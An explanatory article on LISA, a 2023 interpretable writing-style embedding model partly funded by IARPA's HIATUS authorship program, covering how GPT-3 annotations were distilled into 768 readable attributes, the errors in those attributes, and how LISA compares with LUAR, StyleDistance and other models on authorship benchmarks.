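# LISA and interpretable writing-style embeddings in the IARPA HIATUS program

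## What did HIATUS require of an authorship model?

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, often to find out who wrote a text. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry et al., 2025) traces it back to 1440, when Lorenzo Valla used textual analysis to prove the *Donation of Constantine* a forgery. Later cases include the authorship of *The Federalist Papers* and the Unabomber investigation. Neural networks now do much of this work, and they are more accurate than the older methods, but their answers are much harder to explain.

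LISA (Linguistically-Interpretable Style Attribute) is a 2023 model from the University of Pennsylvania and Columbia University. It describes a text with 768 scores, each tied to a readable statement such as "The author is using an emoji." Some of its funding came from HIATUS, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA wanted software that could identify an author and explain the choice to a person.

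### Style as a list of numbers

Authorship attribution is the task of finding a text's writer among several candidates, or finding other documents by the same writer in a large collection. Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether one person wrote two given texts. Both tasks can use a style embedding, a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts in similar styles get similar lists.

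A crude embedding might consist of two numbers, exclamation marks per sentence and contractions per ten words. One forum post might score (0.9, 0.8), another (0.8, 0.9), and a company's annual report (0.0, 0.1). The two posts are close together and the report is far from both. An analyst can use these distances for verification, by setting a distance below which two texts count as the same author's, or for attribution, by ranking the candidates by their distance from the unattributed text. Anyone can check the numbers behind either result by counting the exclamation marks and contractions.

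Neural embeddings give up that convenience, because nobody chooses what their numbers measure. The usual example, and the main comparison for LISA, is LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), which Rafael Rivera-Soto and colleagues published in 2021. It starts from a general language model and adjusts it on texts with known authors. A widely used version learned from over 300 million Reddit comments by one million users, according to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024). The method is contrastive training: pull texts by one author together, push texts by different authors apart. Agarwal and colleagues, who train their own system with the same objective, write the penalty for a text q, whose author also wrote the text p, as

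loss(q) = −log [ exp(s(q,p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q,c)/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity of two vectors, the sum runs over p and a set of texts c by other people, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is small when q is close to p and far from the other texts. Training computes the loss for a batch of texts, adjusts the network's weights to lower it, and repeats this with the next batch. Because the network learns distances rather than a fixed list of names, it also works on authors who weren't in the training data.

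The formula also shows why the resulting numbers have no readable meaning. It contains only similarities between texts, so rotating the whole cloud of vectors about the origin could change every number in every vector while leaving the loss unchanged. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues, 2023) states that a vector's coordinates, length and direction mean nothing by themselves, and that the vector is informative only in relation to others.

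The loss also does nothing to separate style from subject matter. If one person in the training data writes only about beekeeping, the word "hive" is a strong clue to that person. According to *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), the training objective determines which similarities an embedding preserves, and this objective preserves whatever distinguishes authors. Topical clues fail when people change subject. One author in the HIATUS data wrote both instructions for a curtain tie-back and a news piece on the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. A model that matches by topic will pair the tie-back instructions with someone else's instructions for a homemade rug.

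Wang and colleagues tested how much LUAR relies on topic rather than style. When they hid nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs during training, nearly half of all the words, the rankings changed only modestly. They also ran Reddit queries through a paraphrasing program, which keeps the meaning and alters the wording. LUAR's mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first correct result) fell from 0.263 to 0.026, level with a general-purpose meaning model that had scored 0.043 before paraphrasing. LUAR therefore relies mostly on style, but Wang and colleagues think some topic remains in it and doubt that anyone can separate the two completely.

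### The trilemma and the three tasks

IARPA opened the program to bids in February 2022 with a solicitation, *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program*. It describes the defects of three existing ways to identify authors. Manual comparison takes a lot of time and rare expertise. Older classifiers, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, expose more of their rationale, but someone has to choose the features in advance, and they need a lot of text from every author. Neural language models need little human effort and draw on a very wide range of features, but they are too complex for people to interpret or audit. IARPA wanted low effort, a broad feature space and explanations together, and it called the lack of any existing method that delivered all three a trilemma.

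That description was fair in 2022 but no longer is. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026), general-purpose models name an author from a single text and give their reasons in plain language. The instructions call for numbered observations, each with an exact quotation, a strength rating and a reason, followed by the deciding factor. This approach is cheap, broad and readable. But a readable explanation may not be faithful, meaning that the reasons a model gives may not be what actually produced its decision.

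Every bidder had to take on all three of the program's tasks:

- **Feature space.** Build an encoder that places texts by one author near one another, whatever their genre, topic or language.
- **Attribution.** Use that encoder to give each document in a collection a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to share an author with the query.
- **Privacy.** Rewrite a document so that attribution fails, without damaging its fluency or meaning.

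IARPA planned to run each team's privacy software against the other teams' attribution software, on documents that no team had seen. The texts would also get harder with each phase. Phase 1 covered English documents of more than 700 words. Phase 2 added a second language and texts of 100 to 200 words. Phase 3 added two more languages, texts of 20 to 30 words, and some documents with several authors.

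These were the targets for long texts. The privacy and explanation rows applied to texts of every length.

| Requirement | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature space: success at 8 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Feature space: success at 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Attribution: true accepts at false accepts | 85% at 10% | 85% at 5% | 90% at 1% |
| Privacy: change in rival systems' attribution score | −20% | −40% | −70% |
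| Explanations | Testers and teams design a protocol | Testers apply it | Testers apply it |

Success at 8 is the chance that a document by the right author appears among the top eight results. The attribution target combines the share of genuine matches a system accepts with the share of wrong documents it accepts. Among 10,000 documents by other people, a 10% false accept rate means 1,000 false alarms, so a system that only just met the Phase 1 target could have done little more than narrow a search. The target was still considerably stricter than IARPA's earlier draft. *Welcome to the HIATUS Proposers' Day!*, an IARPA briefing for bidders five weeks earlier, gave a draft target of 85% true accepts at 50% false accepts.

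### The explanation requirement

IARPA set no numerical target for explanations in any phase. It required them from both attribution and privacy systems and called the requirement critical, but left the question of how to measure them to be settled during Phase 1. The teams were to propose evaluation methods by month 7, the testers were to present a combined framework in month 11, and the final protocol was due in month 18.

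IARPA was more definite about what would not be enough. Explanation software at the time mostly highlighted the text that a model "attends" to, or weights heavily, when it makes a prediction. IARPA told bidders at the briefing that this was "not sufficient", and the solicitation explains that a highlighted span does not identify a linguistic feature or structure. If a system highlights "dont", the reader cannot tell whether the clue is the negation, the contraction or the missing apostrophe. Wang and colleagues add that such highlighting is not guaranteed to be faithful to the underlying model.

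IARPA instead wanted a "verifiable linguistic fingerprint". When a bidder asked what that meant, IARPA's *Industry Questions and Government Responses* (2022) defined it as a description of the traits that identify an author, provided that someone can show the description to be "true, accurate and/or justified". This standard is loose because a feature can be truly present in a text and typical of its author without having affected the model's decision.

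The solicitation described two kinds of user. A non-expert analyst would read the explanations to understand the system's reasoning, flag spurious attributions and judge how much confidence to place in a result. An expert with advanced knowledge of linguistics would use them for much more detailed analysis. An explanation that helps the linguist, such as a remark about subordinate clauses, may be useless to the analyst.

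IARPA also suggested two tests. In one, people would re-rank a set of highly ranked documents using only the explanations, and the testers would compare their accuracy with that of the original ranking. In the other, people would edit highly ranked documents to defeat attribution, and the testers would measure how far the edits succeeded. The re-ranking test measures whether an explanation is useful, but a persuasive explanation could pass it by citing features the system never used, if those features happened to identify the author. The editing test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, provided the edited text goes back into the system that gave the explanation, because removing a feature the system never used should change little. Even then, the result can be hard to interpret because an edit seldom changes only one feature.

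### What the rules favoured

The solicitation excluded several approaches, including any that relied "exclusively on predetermined sets of linguistic features selected by humans". This ruled out the most obvious way to provide an explanation, which is using only a fixed list of traceable features, such as counts of function words or punctuation marks. A reader can check the values of traceable features by pointing to or counting things in the text.

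In another exchange, a bidder asked about an algorithm that gives "reason codes" based on features identified by the forensic linguist Robert Leonard, and said that courts had admitted those features through Leonard's testimony in murder cases. IARPA replied that it wanted solutions well beyond current capabilities and did not, in general, fund incremental improvements, but that it welcomed new approaches that drew on forensic linguistics. Because of the word "exclusively", a team could also combine hand-picked features with learned ones. On balance, the rules favoured methods that find features in data and then put them into words. LISA fits that description fairly well, since a language model wrote most of its attributes.

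LISA fits the HIATUS requirements well, but that does not show that the program shaped its design. In *Learning Interpretable Style Embeddings via Prompting LLMs*, Patel, Rao and colleagues (2023) acknowledge support from HIATUS, two programs of the US defence research agency DARPA (KAIROS and LwLL), and the National Science Foundation. Their stated motive is courtroom use. They argue that neural style models are hard to use in real attribution cases because interpretability and verification are critical for legal admissibility. They do not present LISA as an answer to the HIATUS targets, and they test it on other benchmarks.

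### The teams and the missing results

IARPA's *HIATUS* (2022), an October announcement, lists Penn as one of six lead organisations. The others were Charles River Analytics, Leidos, Raytheon BBN, SRI International and the University of Southern California. The testers came from the University of Maryland and two national laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Livermore, which also distributes LUAR's code.

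Under the solicitation, the program was to run for 42 months, from the end of September 2022 to the end of March 2026. By March 2024 the schedule had grown to 45 months, with a first phase of 21 months instead of 18, according to IARPA's fact sheet *HIATUS* (2024). The fact sheet still lists all six leads, but IARPA's undated program web page, *HIATUS*, lists only Raytheon BBN, Southern California and Penn, without giving a reason. IARPA had reserved the right to decide on each later phase according to performance, funding and its own priorities, so it is plausible that the other three were cut between phases.

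The program's planned 45-month term began in late 2022 and ended around the middle of 2026. There appear to be no public scores from the hidden tests, for either accuracy or explanations, and no closing announcement. Research funded by the program was still appearing in April 2026, when *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) credited a HIATUS contract.

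The nearest public substitute is the development data, which IARPA released to researchers. Steven Fincke and Elizabeth Boschee's *Separating Style from Substance* (2024) describes the Phase 1 set as documents of 350 words or more in five genres, including some that IARPA had authors write in more than one genre. On this set, the best system from Agarwal and colleagues, the Southern California team, reached a success at 8 of 48.3%, against 7.2% for LUAR. On the medium-length Phase 2 set, it reached 68.4%, against 18.2% for LUAR. Both of the team's results are well below the 85% that IARPA first asked for at each length. The comparison is rough, because "long" documents start at half the length the solicitation specified and the correct match always comes from a different genre than the query. Agarwal and colleagues report only ranking scores, so no such comparison is possible for explanations.

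## How does LISA turn a text into 768 readable scores?

LISA's scores come from a chain of three language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 described the style of a sample of Reddit posts in plain English. A smaller model called SFAM learned from those descriptions to judge whether a given statement about style fits a given text. LISA then learned to reproduce SFAM's judgments on 768 chosen statements, all at once. Nobody corrected the labels at any stage, which kept the method cheap but meant that GPT-3's mistakes could carry over into the final scores.

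### GPT-3 writes the labels

To train such a model, Patel and colleagues needed a large set of texts labelled for hundreds of style attributes. None existed, and they judged that paying linguists to label the texts would cost too much, so they used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, instead. For the texts, they took ten random posts from each of 1,000 random Reddit users and kept at most the first 25 sentences of each post.

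GPT-3 then described every post 93 times, each time with a different prompt. Six of the prompts are open-ended. Five of these are requests for a long paragraph on the post's grammar, vocabulary, punctuation, grammar errors or spelling errors, and the sixth is a request for a description by a forensic linguist psychoanalysing the writer. Each of the other 87 is a question about whether the text contains one feature, such as sarcasm, the passive voice, hyphenated words or an Oxford comma. Patel and colleagues took these features from surveys of stylometry. Around twenty of them, including words related to food, religion, money and pets, are closer to subject matter than to style.

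In response to a second prompt, GPT-3 rewrote each description as a list of short sentences in the form "The author is X" or "The author uses X". For example, one of the posts contains the sentence "I'll have to watch for that next time I watch it." In GPT-3's description, the writer uses contractions such as "I'll" to emphasise excitement. The rewritten list keeps the contraction and drops the motive, which was a guess, but it also keeps looser claims, such as that the author is expressing enthusiasm.

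The result is a dataset called StyleGenome, with 1,255,874 different attributes and 5,490,847 pairs of a text and an attribute. That is about 550 attributes per post. The average attribute appears with only four or five posts, because Patel and colleagues did not merge different wordings of the same idea. For example, "The author creates a conversational tone" and "The author has a conversational tone" count as two attributes. Building the dataset took 1.86 million calls to GPT-3 and cost about $8,000, or $8 per Reddit user.

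### SFAM scores one attribute at a time

SFAM (Style Feature Agreement Model) takes a style attribute and a text, and returns a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the text is to have that attribute. A score of 0.88 for "The author is using an emoji" means that the text probably contains an emoji, not that it contains many. Patel and colleagues built SFAM from T5, a much smaller language model than GPT-3. Because SFAM takes the attribute as a sentence, it can give similar scores to two wordings of the same attribute, and it can score attributes that were not in its training data.

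Training also requires examples of texts that lack an attribute, and StyleGenome contains only positive labels. If GPT-3 didn't call a post polite, the post may still be polite. Patel and colleagues therefore constructed the negative examples in three steps:

1. Take an attribute, and use a general-purpose meaning model to find the 10,000 attributes least similar to it.
2. Pick one of those dissimilar attributes at random.
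3. Pick a post that GPT-3 labelled with the dissimilar attribute, and treat it as a post that lacks the original one.

Half of every training batch consisted of such negatives. The procedure is reasonable but rough, because two attributes can differ in meaning without excluding each other. A sentence about Oxford commas is far in meaning from one about politeness, but many polite people use Oxford commas, so some of the negatives must be wrong. The procedure also cannot select near misses, such as excited posts with no exclamation marks, which a model needs in order to learn what "two exclamation marks" means.

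To find out which prompts mattered, Patel and colleagues trained SFAM on different parts of the data and compared F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. The open-ended prompts alone gave 0.865, the targeted prompts alone 0.898, and both together 0.920. Adding more Reddit users also helped. The correct answers in this test were GPT-3's own labels, so the high scores show that SFAM reproduces those labels well, but not that the labels describe the texts accurately.

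### From 1.26 million attributes to 768

The number 768 is arbitrary. Patel and colleagues chose it to match earlier style vectors and BERT, a widely used language model. The first 87 attributes correspond to the targeted prompts, although the published list includes "swear words" twice, so only 86 of them are distinct. The remaining 681 come from StyleGenome, by way of these filters:

- **Frequency.** The attribute appears for at least 10 of the 1,000 users and at most 600, which removes both oddities and statements that fit nearly everyone.
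- **Duplication.** Its similarity to every attribute already chosen is at most 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical.
- **Form.** It has at most 120 characters, all of them plain ASCII.
- **Wording.** It does not contain "not", "avoids", "mentions" or quotation marks. The first two signal negative statements, and the others tend to signal content.

"The author is using an emoji" is one of the 681 discovered attributes, since none of the targeted prompts covers emojis. Because LISA includes discovered attributes like this one, it does not violate the HIATUS ban on purely hand-picked features.

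SFAM would have to run 768 times to describe a single text. To avoid this, Patel and colleagues ran it on a million more Reddit posts and used the results to train a new model, LISA, to predict all 768 scores in one pass. This is called distillation. On 10,000 posts held out from training, LISA's mean squared error against SFAM's scores was 0.005, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.07. Distillation added little error, so most of LISA's errors probably come from the earlier steps.

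### From scores to a distance

The plain distance between two texts' scores counts every attribute equally, so a difference in emoji use matters as much as a difference in whether the author "is scornful". Patel and colleagues did not consider that distance particularly meaningful. They tried two small layers on top of LISA and trained only those layers, contrastively, on texts with known authors.

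The simpler layer is a weight vector w, with one weight for each attribute. If x and y are the two lists of scores, then

distance² = Σ w_d² (x_d − y_d)²

and the sum runs over the 768 attributes. Each attribute adds its own term, so its share of the total can be read off directly. In one of the paper's examples, an explanation of electrical plugs scores 0.00 for using an emoji, and a message about a game, which ends in a typed smiley, scores 0.88. The squared difference is 0.77. With an invented weight of 2, the emoji attribute adds 4 × 0.77, or about 3.1. If the whole squared distance were 31, also an invented figure, emoji use would account for a tenth of it.

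The other layer is a matrix W with 768 rows and 64 columns. It replaces the 768 scores with 64 new numbers, each a weighted sum of all 768. The squared distance is now

distance² = Σ_j [ Σ_d W_dj (x_d − y_d) ]²

where j runs over the 64 columns. Squaring a sum produces products of different attributes, and these belong to no single attribute. The same two texts also differ on "The author uses an emoticon at the end", with scores of 0.02 and 0.87. Suppose that one column of W gives this attribute and the emoji attribute a weight of 1 each and ignores everything else. The column then contributes

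(0.88 + 0.85)² = 0.77 + 0.72 + 1.50 = 2.99

Half of this comes from the product of the two differences. If one of the weights were −1, the column would contribute (0.88 − 0.85)², which is almost nothing, even though the texts differ sharply on both attributes. Patel and colleagues describe both layers as simple and interpretable, which is true of the vector but only partly true of the matrix.

They nevertheless used a matrix version for their worked explanations, which list the top attributes that two texts share and the top attributes that separate them. An appendix gives the ranking rule. The importance of an attribute is the amount by which the distance would shrink if that attribute were left out. Dividing this by the total importance of all attributes gives a share, and then

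common(d) = share(d) × x_d × y_d

distinct(d) = share(d) × max(x_d, y_d) × [1 − min(x_d, y_d)]

An attribute ranks as distinct when it affects the distance between two texts and is high in one and low in the other. This rule works for the emoji example. The rule for common attributes is odder, because an attribute on which both texts score exactly 1.00 can never be listed as common. Leaving it out doesn't change the distance, so its importance is zero.

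A more serious problem is that the formula leaves out the matrix. As printed, it uses the raw 768 scores, so it ranks attributes by their part in the plain distance rather than in the distance the system computed. An attribute could top the list even if W gave it almost no weight. The published examples don't settle what the software did. For two texts by one author, the printed formula ranks "formal and professional language" (0.91 and 0.84) above "a combination of technical terms and everyday language" (0.96 and 0.98), with a value about ten times as large, but the paper lists them in the opposite order. Either the software used the matrix in a way the formula doesn't show, or the list is not in rank order. In both cases, readers cannot rely on these explanations to describe the comparison accurately.

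### Are the scores true?

Even a perfect explanation of the distance is of little use if the scores are wrong. Patel and colleagues compared SFAM's scores with human labels in 55 comparisons across 21 datasets. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.342 and varied very widely.

| Statement given to SFAM | Dataset | Correlation |
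|---|---|---|
| uses a negative tone | Yelp reviews | 0.788 |
| uses informal language | Online communication | 0.599 |
| uses informal language | Yahoo Answers | 0.200 |
| uses offensive language | Social media posts | 0.401 |
| uses African-American Vernacular English | Dialect dataset | 0.238 |
| uses incorrect grammar | CoLA (acceptability judgments) | 0.078 |
| uses simple language | Simple Wikipedia | 0.043 |
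| uses incorrect grammar | BLiMP (paired sentences) | 0.020 |
| is a Democrat | Political slant | 0.005 |

The average overstates how well SFAM measures style, because about two-thirds of the comparisons concern emotions and six more concern positive or negative sentiment. The other 13 average only 0.17. Some of those 13 are unfair tests, since a style model shouldn't be expected to identify Democrats. The failure on grammar is more worrying, because grammatical errors are a classic clue to authorship. Patel and colleagues attribute it to GPT-3, citing earlier evidence that language models struggled to recognise ungrammatical sentences. None of the 55 comparisons covers the features that are easiest to check by counting, such as emojis, contractions and punctuation marks.

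Patel and colleagues also inspected LISA's own output by hand. They took 100 random texts, looked at the 20 highest-scoring attributes of each, and estimated how often four kinds of failure occurred among these 2,000 annotations:

- **Fundamental errors (10%).** The attribute is absent from the text, or the text shows its opposite.
- **Spurious correlations (6%).** LISA responds to something that tends to accompany the attribute.
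- **Content posing as style (3%).** The attribute describes a subject, as in "The author is discussing a television show."
- **Style conflated with content (2%).** A text that contains the word "caution" scores high on "The author is cautious."

If these categories don't overlap, about one in five of LISA's most confident statements is faulty. The check could find only false alarms, because an attribute that LISA missed would score too low to be among the top 20.

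LISA fails most clearly on a post that reads "13 POT MORDE BABY WOOOOOOOOOOOO". It gives the post 1.00 for "The author uses two exclamation marks", although the post contains none. Patel and colleagues explain that LISA has learned to associate this attribute with excited writing in general. The lack of near misses in SFAM's training may have contributed. The exclamation-mark dimension measures something like excitement, so an analyst who trusted its label would report a punctuation habit that the author did not show. LISA also wrongly gives the post 1.00 for using swear words and for using a single word.

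That mistake is easy to catch, since anyone can look for exclamation marks. A reader can't check a score for "The author is ungenerous" by counting anything in the text, which is why *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025) favours traceable features for forensic work. An analyst can partly address this by running LISA on each sentence separately to see which ones raise the score for the whole passage. In one example from the LISA paper, this traces an emoji score to a smiley at the end. This method locates the evidence for a score, but the reader still has to judge whether the evidence fits the label.

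Patel and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that the annotations "cannot be fully relied on yet", and that a fixed set of 768 attributes is a poor substitute for the word counts and rare phrases that forensic linguists use. They also note that StyleGenome contains only English posts from Reddit. They expected larger datasets and better language models to improve the results.

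### Newer annotators

That expectation remains largely untested for authorship. Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) came closest to a full repeat in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, but their purpose was to tailor explanations to groups such as biologists and game developers. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to annotate 5,500 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange with 92 of LISA's 93 prompts, leaving out the duplicate. They then trained new versions of both SFAM and LISA on the results.

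Qwen hallucinated with the original prompt wording, so Fichtel and colleagues told it to keep its answer short when a feature was absent and to add no new information when rewriting a description. They also found that their model's predictions worked well enough as a whole profile but were less reliable for individual attributes. This matters for LISA too, because its explanations cite individual attributes. They did not check the new labels against human judgments of style, so their work doesn't show whether a newer annotator is more accurate.

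A HIATUS-funded project had already applied LISA's general method to authorship attribution, without rebuilding LISA. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution*, Alshomary, Ri and colleagues (2024) prompted Llama 3 8B for "The author is X" sentences about the program's own texts and condensed them into 1,470 features. Human raters then scored whether a feature applied nowhere in a text (1), somewhere (2) or often (3). Features that the system selected for a text averaged 2.41. Those it selected as a poor fit still averaged 2.10, which suggests that many such labels are broad enough to suit almost any text.

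Alshomary and colleagues also tested whether Llama described authors consistently. They prompted it repeatedly about the same author and tracked the running average of the features it named, which settled after about 20 rounds. This is weak evidence of consistency, because each new round has less effect on a running average no matter how erratic the answers are. Their main experiments used a single round.

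*StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reverses the procedure by starting with the label and generating text to match it. For each of 40 features, GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning, one with the feature and one with less of it or none. Human judges found the labels correct 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is a much more direct check than StyleGenome had, but StyleDistance covers far fewer features and its embedding does not have readable dimensions.

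Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, give a further reason to start from the label. They had language models write texts under known style instructions, then had another model, Ministral-8B, describe the style of each text. Its descriptions matched the true instructions less well than randomly drawn instructions did. The comparison somewhat favours the random instructions, which share stock phrases with the true ones, and Ministral-8B is far from the best model available. Even so, the result casts doubt on the first step of LISA's pipeline, in which a model describes an existing text.

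An exact rerun of the original annotation is probably no longer possible. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI told users of text-davinci-003 to move to another model by January 4, 2024, a month after LISA's publication. Researchers still use the 2023 LISA model. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (October 2026) compares candidate authors by their LISA scores, and *Consistent yet Contextual* (November 2026) includes LISA among six ways to represent style.

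## How much accuracy does LISA give up?

How much accuracy LISA gives up depends heavily on the test. In 2023, Patel and colleagues reported that LISA matches earlier style models, which is roughly true on the test they chose. On a 2026 benchmark of authorship tasks, it scores far below LUAR and about the same as a count of function words. LISA differs from LUAR in several ways besides readability, so the gap between them may not be due to readability alone.

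### Matching sentences by style

The 2023 claim is based on STEL, a test that Anna Wegmann and Dong Nguyen published in 2021. Each item has two anchor sentences with the same meaning and different styles, and two test sentences that differ in the same way. In an invented example, the anchors are "I can't swim" and "I cannot swim", and the test sentences are "We won't stay" and "We will not stay". The model has to pair each test sentence with the anchor in the same style, and random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. Subject matter doesn't help, because both anchors have the same subject.

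STEL-or-Content, which Wegmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a decoy that shares the anchor's subject. The model now gets one anchor, such as "I can't swim", and chooses between "We won't stay" and "I cannot swim". The correct answer is "We won't stay", which matches the anchor's style but not its subject. A model that chooses by subject picks the decoy every time and scores 0 rather than 0.50. A score near zero therefore means that similar meaning nearly always outweighs style, though the model may still have some information about style.

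Patel and colleagues used four contrasts: formal and informal, complex and simple, with and without contractions, and with and without digits in place of letters (as in "gr8"). These are the averages:

| Model | Readable? | STEL | STEL-or-Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA, plain scores | Yes | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| LISA, best weighting | Yes | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| LIWC (counts of words by category) | Yes | 0.63 | Not reported |
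| CISR | No | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| LUAR | No | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| SBERT (general meaning model) | No | 0.75 | 0.01 |

CISR is a 2022 model by Wegmann and colleagues, designed to ignore topic. It is trained to produce similar embeddings for texts by one author on different topics, and dissimilar embeddings for texts by different authors on the same topic.

Whether LISA matches models such as CISR and LUAR depends on how its attributes are weighted. Patel and colleagues tested five versions, and only one beat both models. That version gives each attribute a single weight, learned from the authorship data used to train LUAR. The other four scored between 0.70 and 0.73, slightly below the older models.

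The bigger problem is that STEL barely separates style models from other models. SBERT, which is trained to capture similarity of meaning, ties with LUAR. RoBERTa, a general language model with no training in style, later scored 0.90 on a five-feature version of the test, higher than every style model in that comparison. A good STEL score shows that an embedding contains some information about a few features, but not that it can identify an author. The LISA paper gives no score for attribution or verification, even in its appendices, and uses a verification dataset only to illustrate LISA's explanations.

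In the decoy results, every version of LISA scored 0.05 or below, although Patel and colleagues say its 768-attribute bottleneck limits how much content gets through. This is probably because many of the attributes concern emotion, tone or subject matter, which stay much the same in a paraphrase. Removing a contraction should change only a few of the scores, while a new subject may change dozens. LUAR scored almost as low, but it wasn't designed to ignore topic.

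### StyleDistance

The Penn and Columbia group worked on this weakness next. StyleDistance, which HIATUS partly funded under the same contract number as LISA, does not have readable dimensions and is designed to represent style independently of content. In the StyleDistance paper, Patel and colleagues write that LISA "trades off performance" to make its dimensions interpretable.

They trained the model on the GPT-4 sentence pairs described above, a set called SynthSTEL with 100 pairs for each feature. To keep the sentences varied, each prompt specified a topic taken from a random web page, along with a length, a tense and a point of view. The pairs then supplied about 320,000 training triplets. In one triplet, the anchor a is an active sentence about a designer leather product, the positive p is an active sentence about tropical diseases, and the negative n is the leather sentence in the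 passive. With f for the embedding, the loss for a triplet is

loss = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.1)

The loss is zero only when the anchor's squared distance to the negative exceeds its squared distance to the positive by at least 0.1. A model that groups sentences by subject puts the two leather sentences close together and incurs a penalty. In half of the triplets, the negative is a paraphrase of the anchor, as here. In the other half, it has a different subject, because in real use the model must also compare unrelated texts. The main version of StyleDistance was trained on an equal mix of these triplets and the real ones used to train CISR.

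StyleDistance scored 0.87 on STEL and 0.29 on STEL-or-Content, with emoji use as a fifth feature. The paper misprints LISA's STEL average as 0.71, but the five scores in LISA's row are 0.73, 0.65, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.77, which average 0.78. The first four scores belong to the best weighted version of LISA from 2023, while the printed average is for plain LISA. The paper also misprints LUAR's average as 0.86, when the scores in its row average 0.79. With both averages corrected, LISA's STEL score is nearly the same as those of the older models, CISR and LUAR, and about 0.09 below StyleDistance's.

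Some of StyleDistance's advantage comes from training on the features in the test. Patel and colleagues checked this with a version trained only on synthetic sentences, which scored 0.31 with the decoy. Its score fell to 0.22, the same as CISR's, when they removed the tested features from its training data, and to 0.18 when they also removed related features. They also built new test items for all 40 SynthSTEL features. On these, LISA scored 0.79 without the decoy, slightly ahead of CISR's 0.76, but only 0.06 with the decoy, against CISR's 0.25.

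The StyleDistance paper also provides the authorship test that the LISA paper lacks. It uses verification datasets from PAN, a long-running series of text forensics competitions, and compares the embeddings of two documents without further training. AUC is the probability that a random same-author pair gets a higher similarity score than a random different-author pair, and guessing again gives 0.50. StyleDistance averaged 0.64, LISA 0.57 and CISR 0.56. LISA's scores were inconsistent, at 0.66 on the 2013 data and 0.43, worse than guessing, on the 2014 data. All three averages are closer to guessing than to reliable verification. The test did not include LUAR.

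### The STEB benchmark

In June 2026, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti directly compared LISA and LUAR on authorship tasks in *STEB*, which tested 40 models on the same 96 datasets. None of the three worked on LISA, but they are not neutral, since Rivera Soto was the lead author of LUAR and Wegmann of STEL and CISR.

For retrieval, a model has to find other texts by the author of a query. The score is the mean reciprocal rank over four English collections, three of which have 500 authors each. The other columns show AUC. All scores are multiplied by 100.

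| Model | Readable? | Retrieval | Verification | Topic helps | Topic can't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | Yes | 42.96 | 65.03 | 84.41 | 47.86 |
| Function-word counts | Yes | 43.14 | 63.10 | 68.40 | 52.30 |
| N-grams | Yes | 50.95 | 66.44 | 77.03 | 51.03 |
| E5-large (general meaning model) | No | 49.91 | 67.16 | 88.54 | 48.21 |
| RoBERTa-base | No | 50.63 | 69.02 | 84.16 | 50.31 |
| StyleDistance | No | 49.61 | 70.44 | 75.52 | 62.18 |
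| CISR | No | 45.87 | 71.57 | 79.39 | 65.56 |
| LUAR-CRUD | No | 77.64 | 76.35 | 86.60 | 61.23 |

LISA trails LUAR-CRUD, the better of two LUAR versions at retrieval, by 35 points on that task and 11 points in verification. It does no better at retrieval than a simple count of 390 function words, such as "the" and "you", and 69 phrases, such as "instead of". N-grams, which are short runs of characters, words or parts of speech, score eight points higher than LISA.

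The last two columns come from PAN datasets, which test whether a model can tell if neighbouring passages have the same author. A change of subject can be a clue to a change of author in the easy sets but not in the hard ones. Rivera Soto and colleagues describe the hard sets inconsistently, as pairs that share no content in one place and as those with the most topic overlap in another, but comparing subjects doesn't help under either description. LISA scores within about two points of LUAR-CRUD on the easy sets and slightly worse than guessing on the hard ones. E5, a model built to compare meanings, shows a similar pattern.

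STEB's broader version of the decoy test, which covers 11 datasets, gives a similar result. LISA scores 16.48, in the same range as most of the meaning models, while CISR scores 33.81 and StyleDistance 44.02. Rivera Soto and colleagues caution that StyleDistance was trained on two of the 11 datasets. Without those two, its lead over CISR shrinks to about two points.

LISA's scores also contain less information about countable features of a text than LUAR-CRUD and RoBERTa-base, whose embeddings people can't read directly. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict 46 quantities from each embedding, including the numbers of verbs and punctuation marks, with each quantity divided into bands. Accuracy was 46.38% from LISA, 53.75% from LUAR-CRUD and 61.32% from RoBERTa-base. However, a person needs a trained classifier to extract this information from the unreadable embeddings.

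### Is readability to blame?

On these figures alone, most of LISA's 35-point gap behind LUAR-CRUD in retrieval could come from suppressing topic rather than from making its dimensions readable. StyleDistance and CISR do not have readable dimensions, yet they trail LUAR-CRUD by 28 and 32 points, only three to seven points less than LISA does. Like LISA, both aim to ignore topic, which can be a real clue to authorship in STEB's retrieval collections. Both started from RoBERTa-base, and training them to ignore content did not raise their retrieval scores above the 50.63 that RoBERTa-base gets without any training in style.

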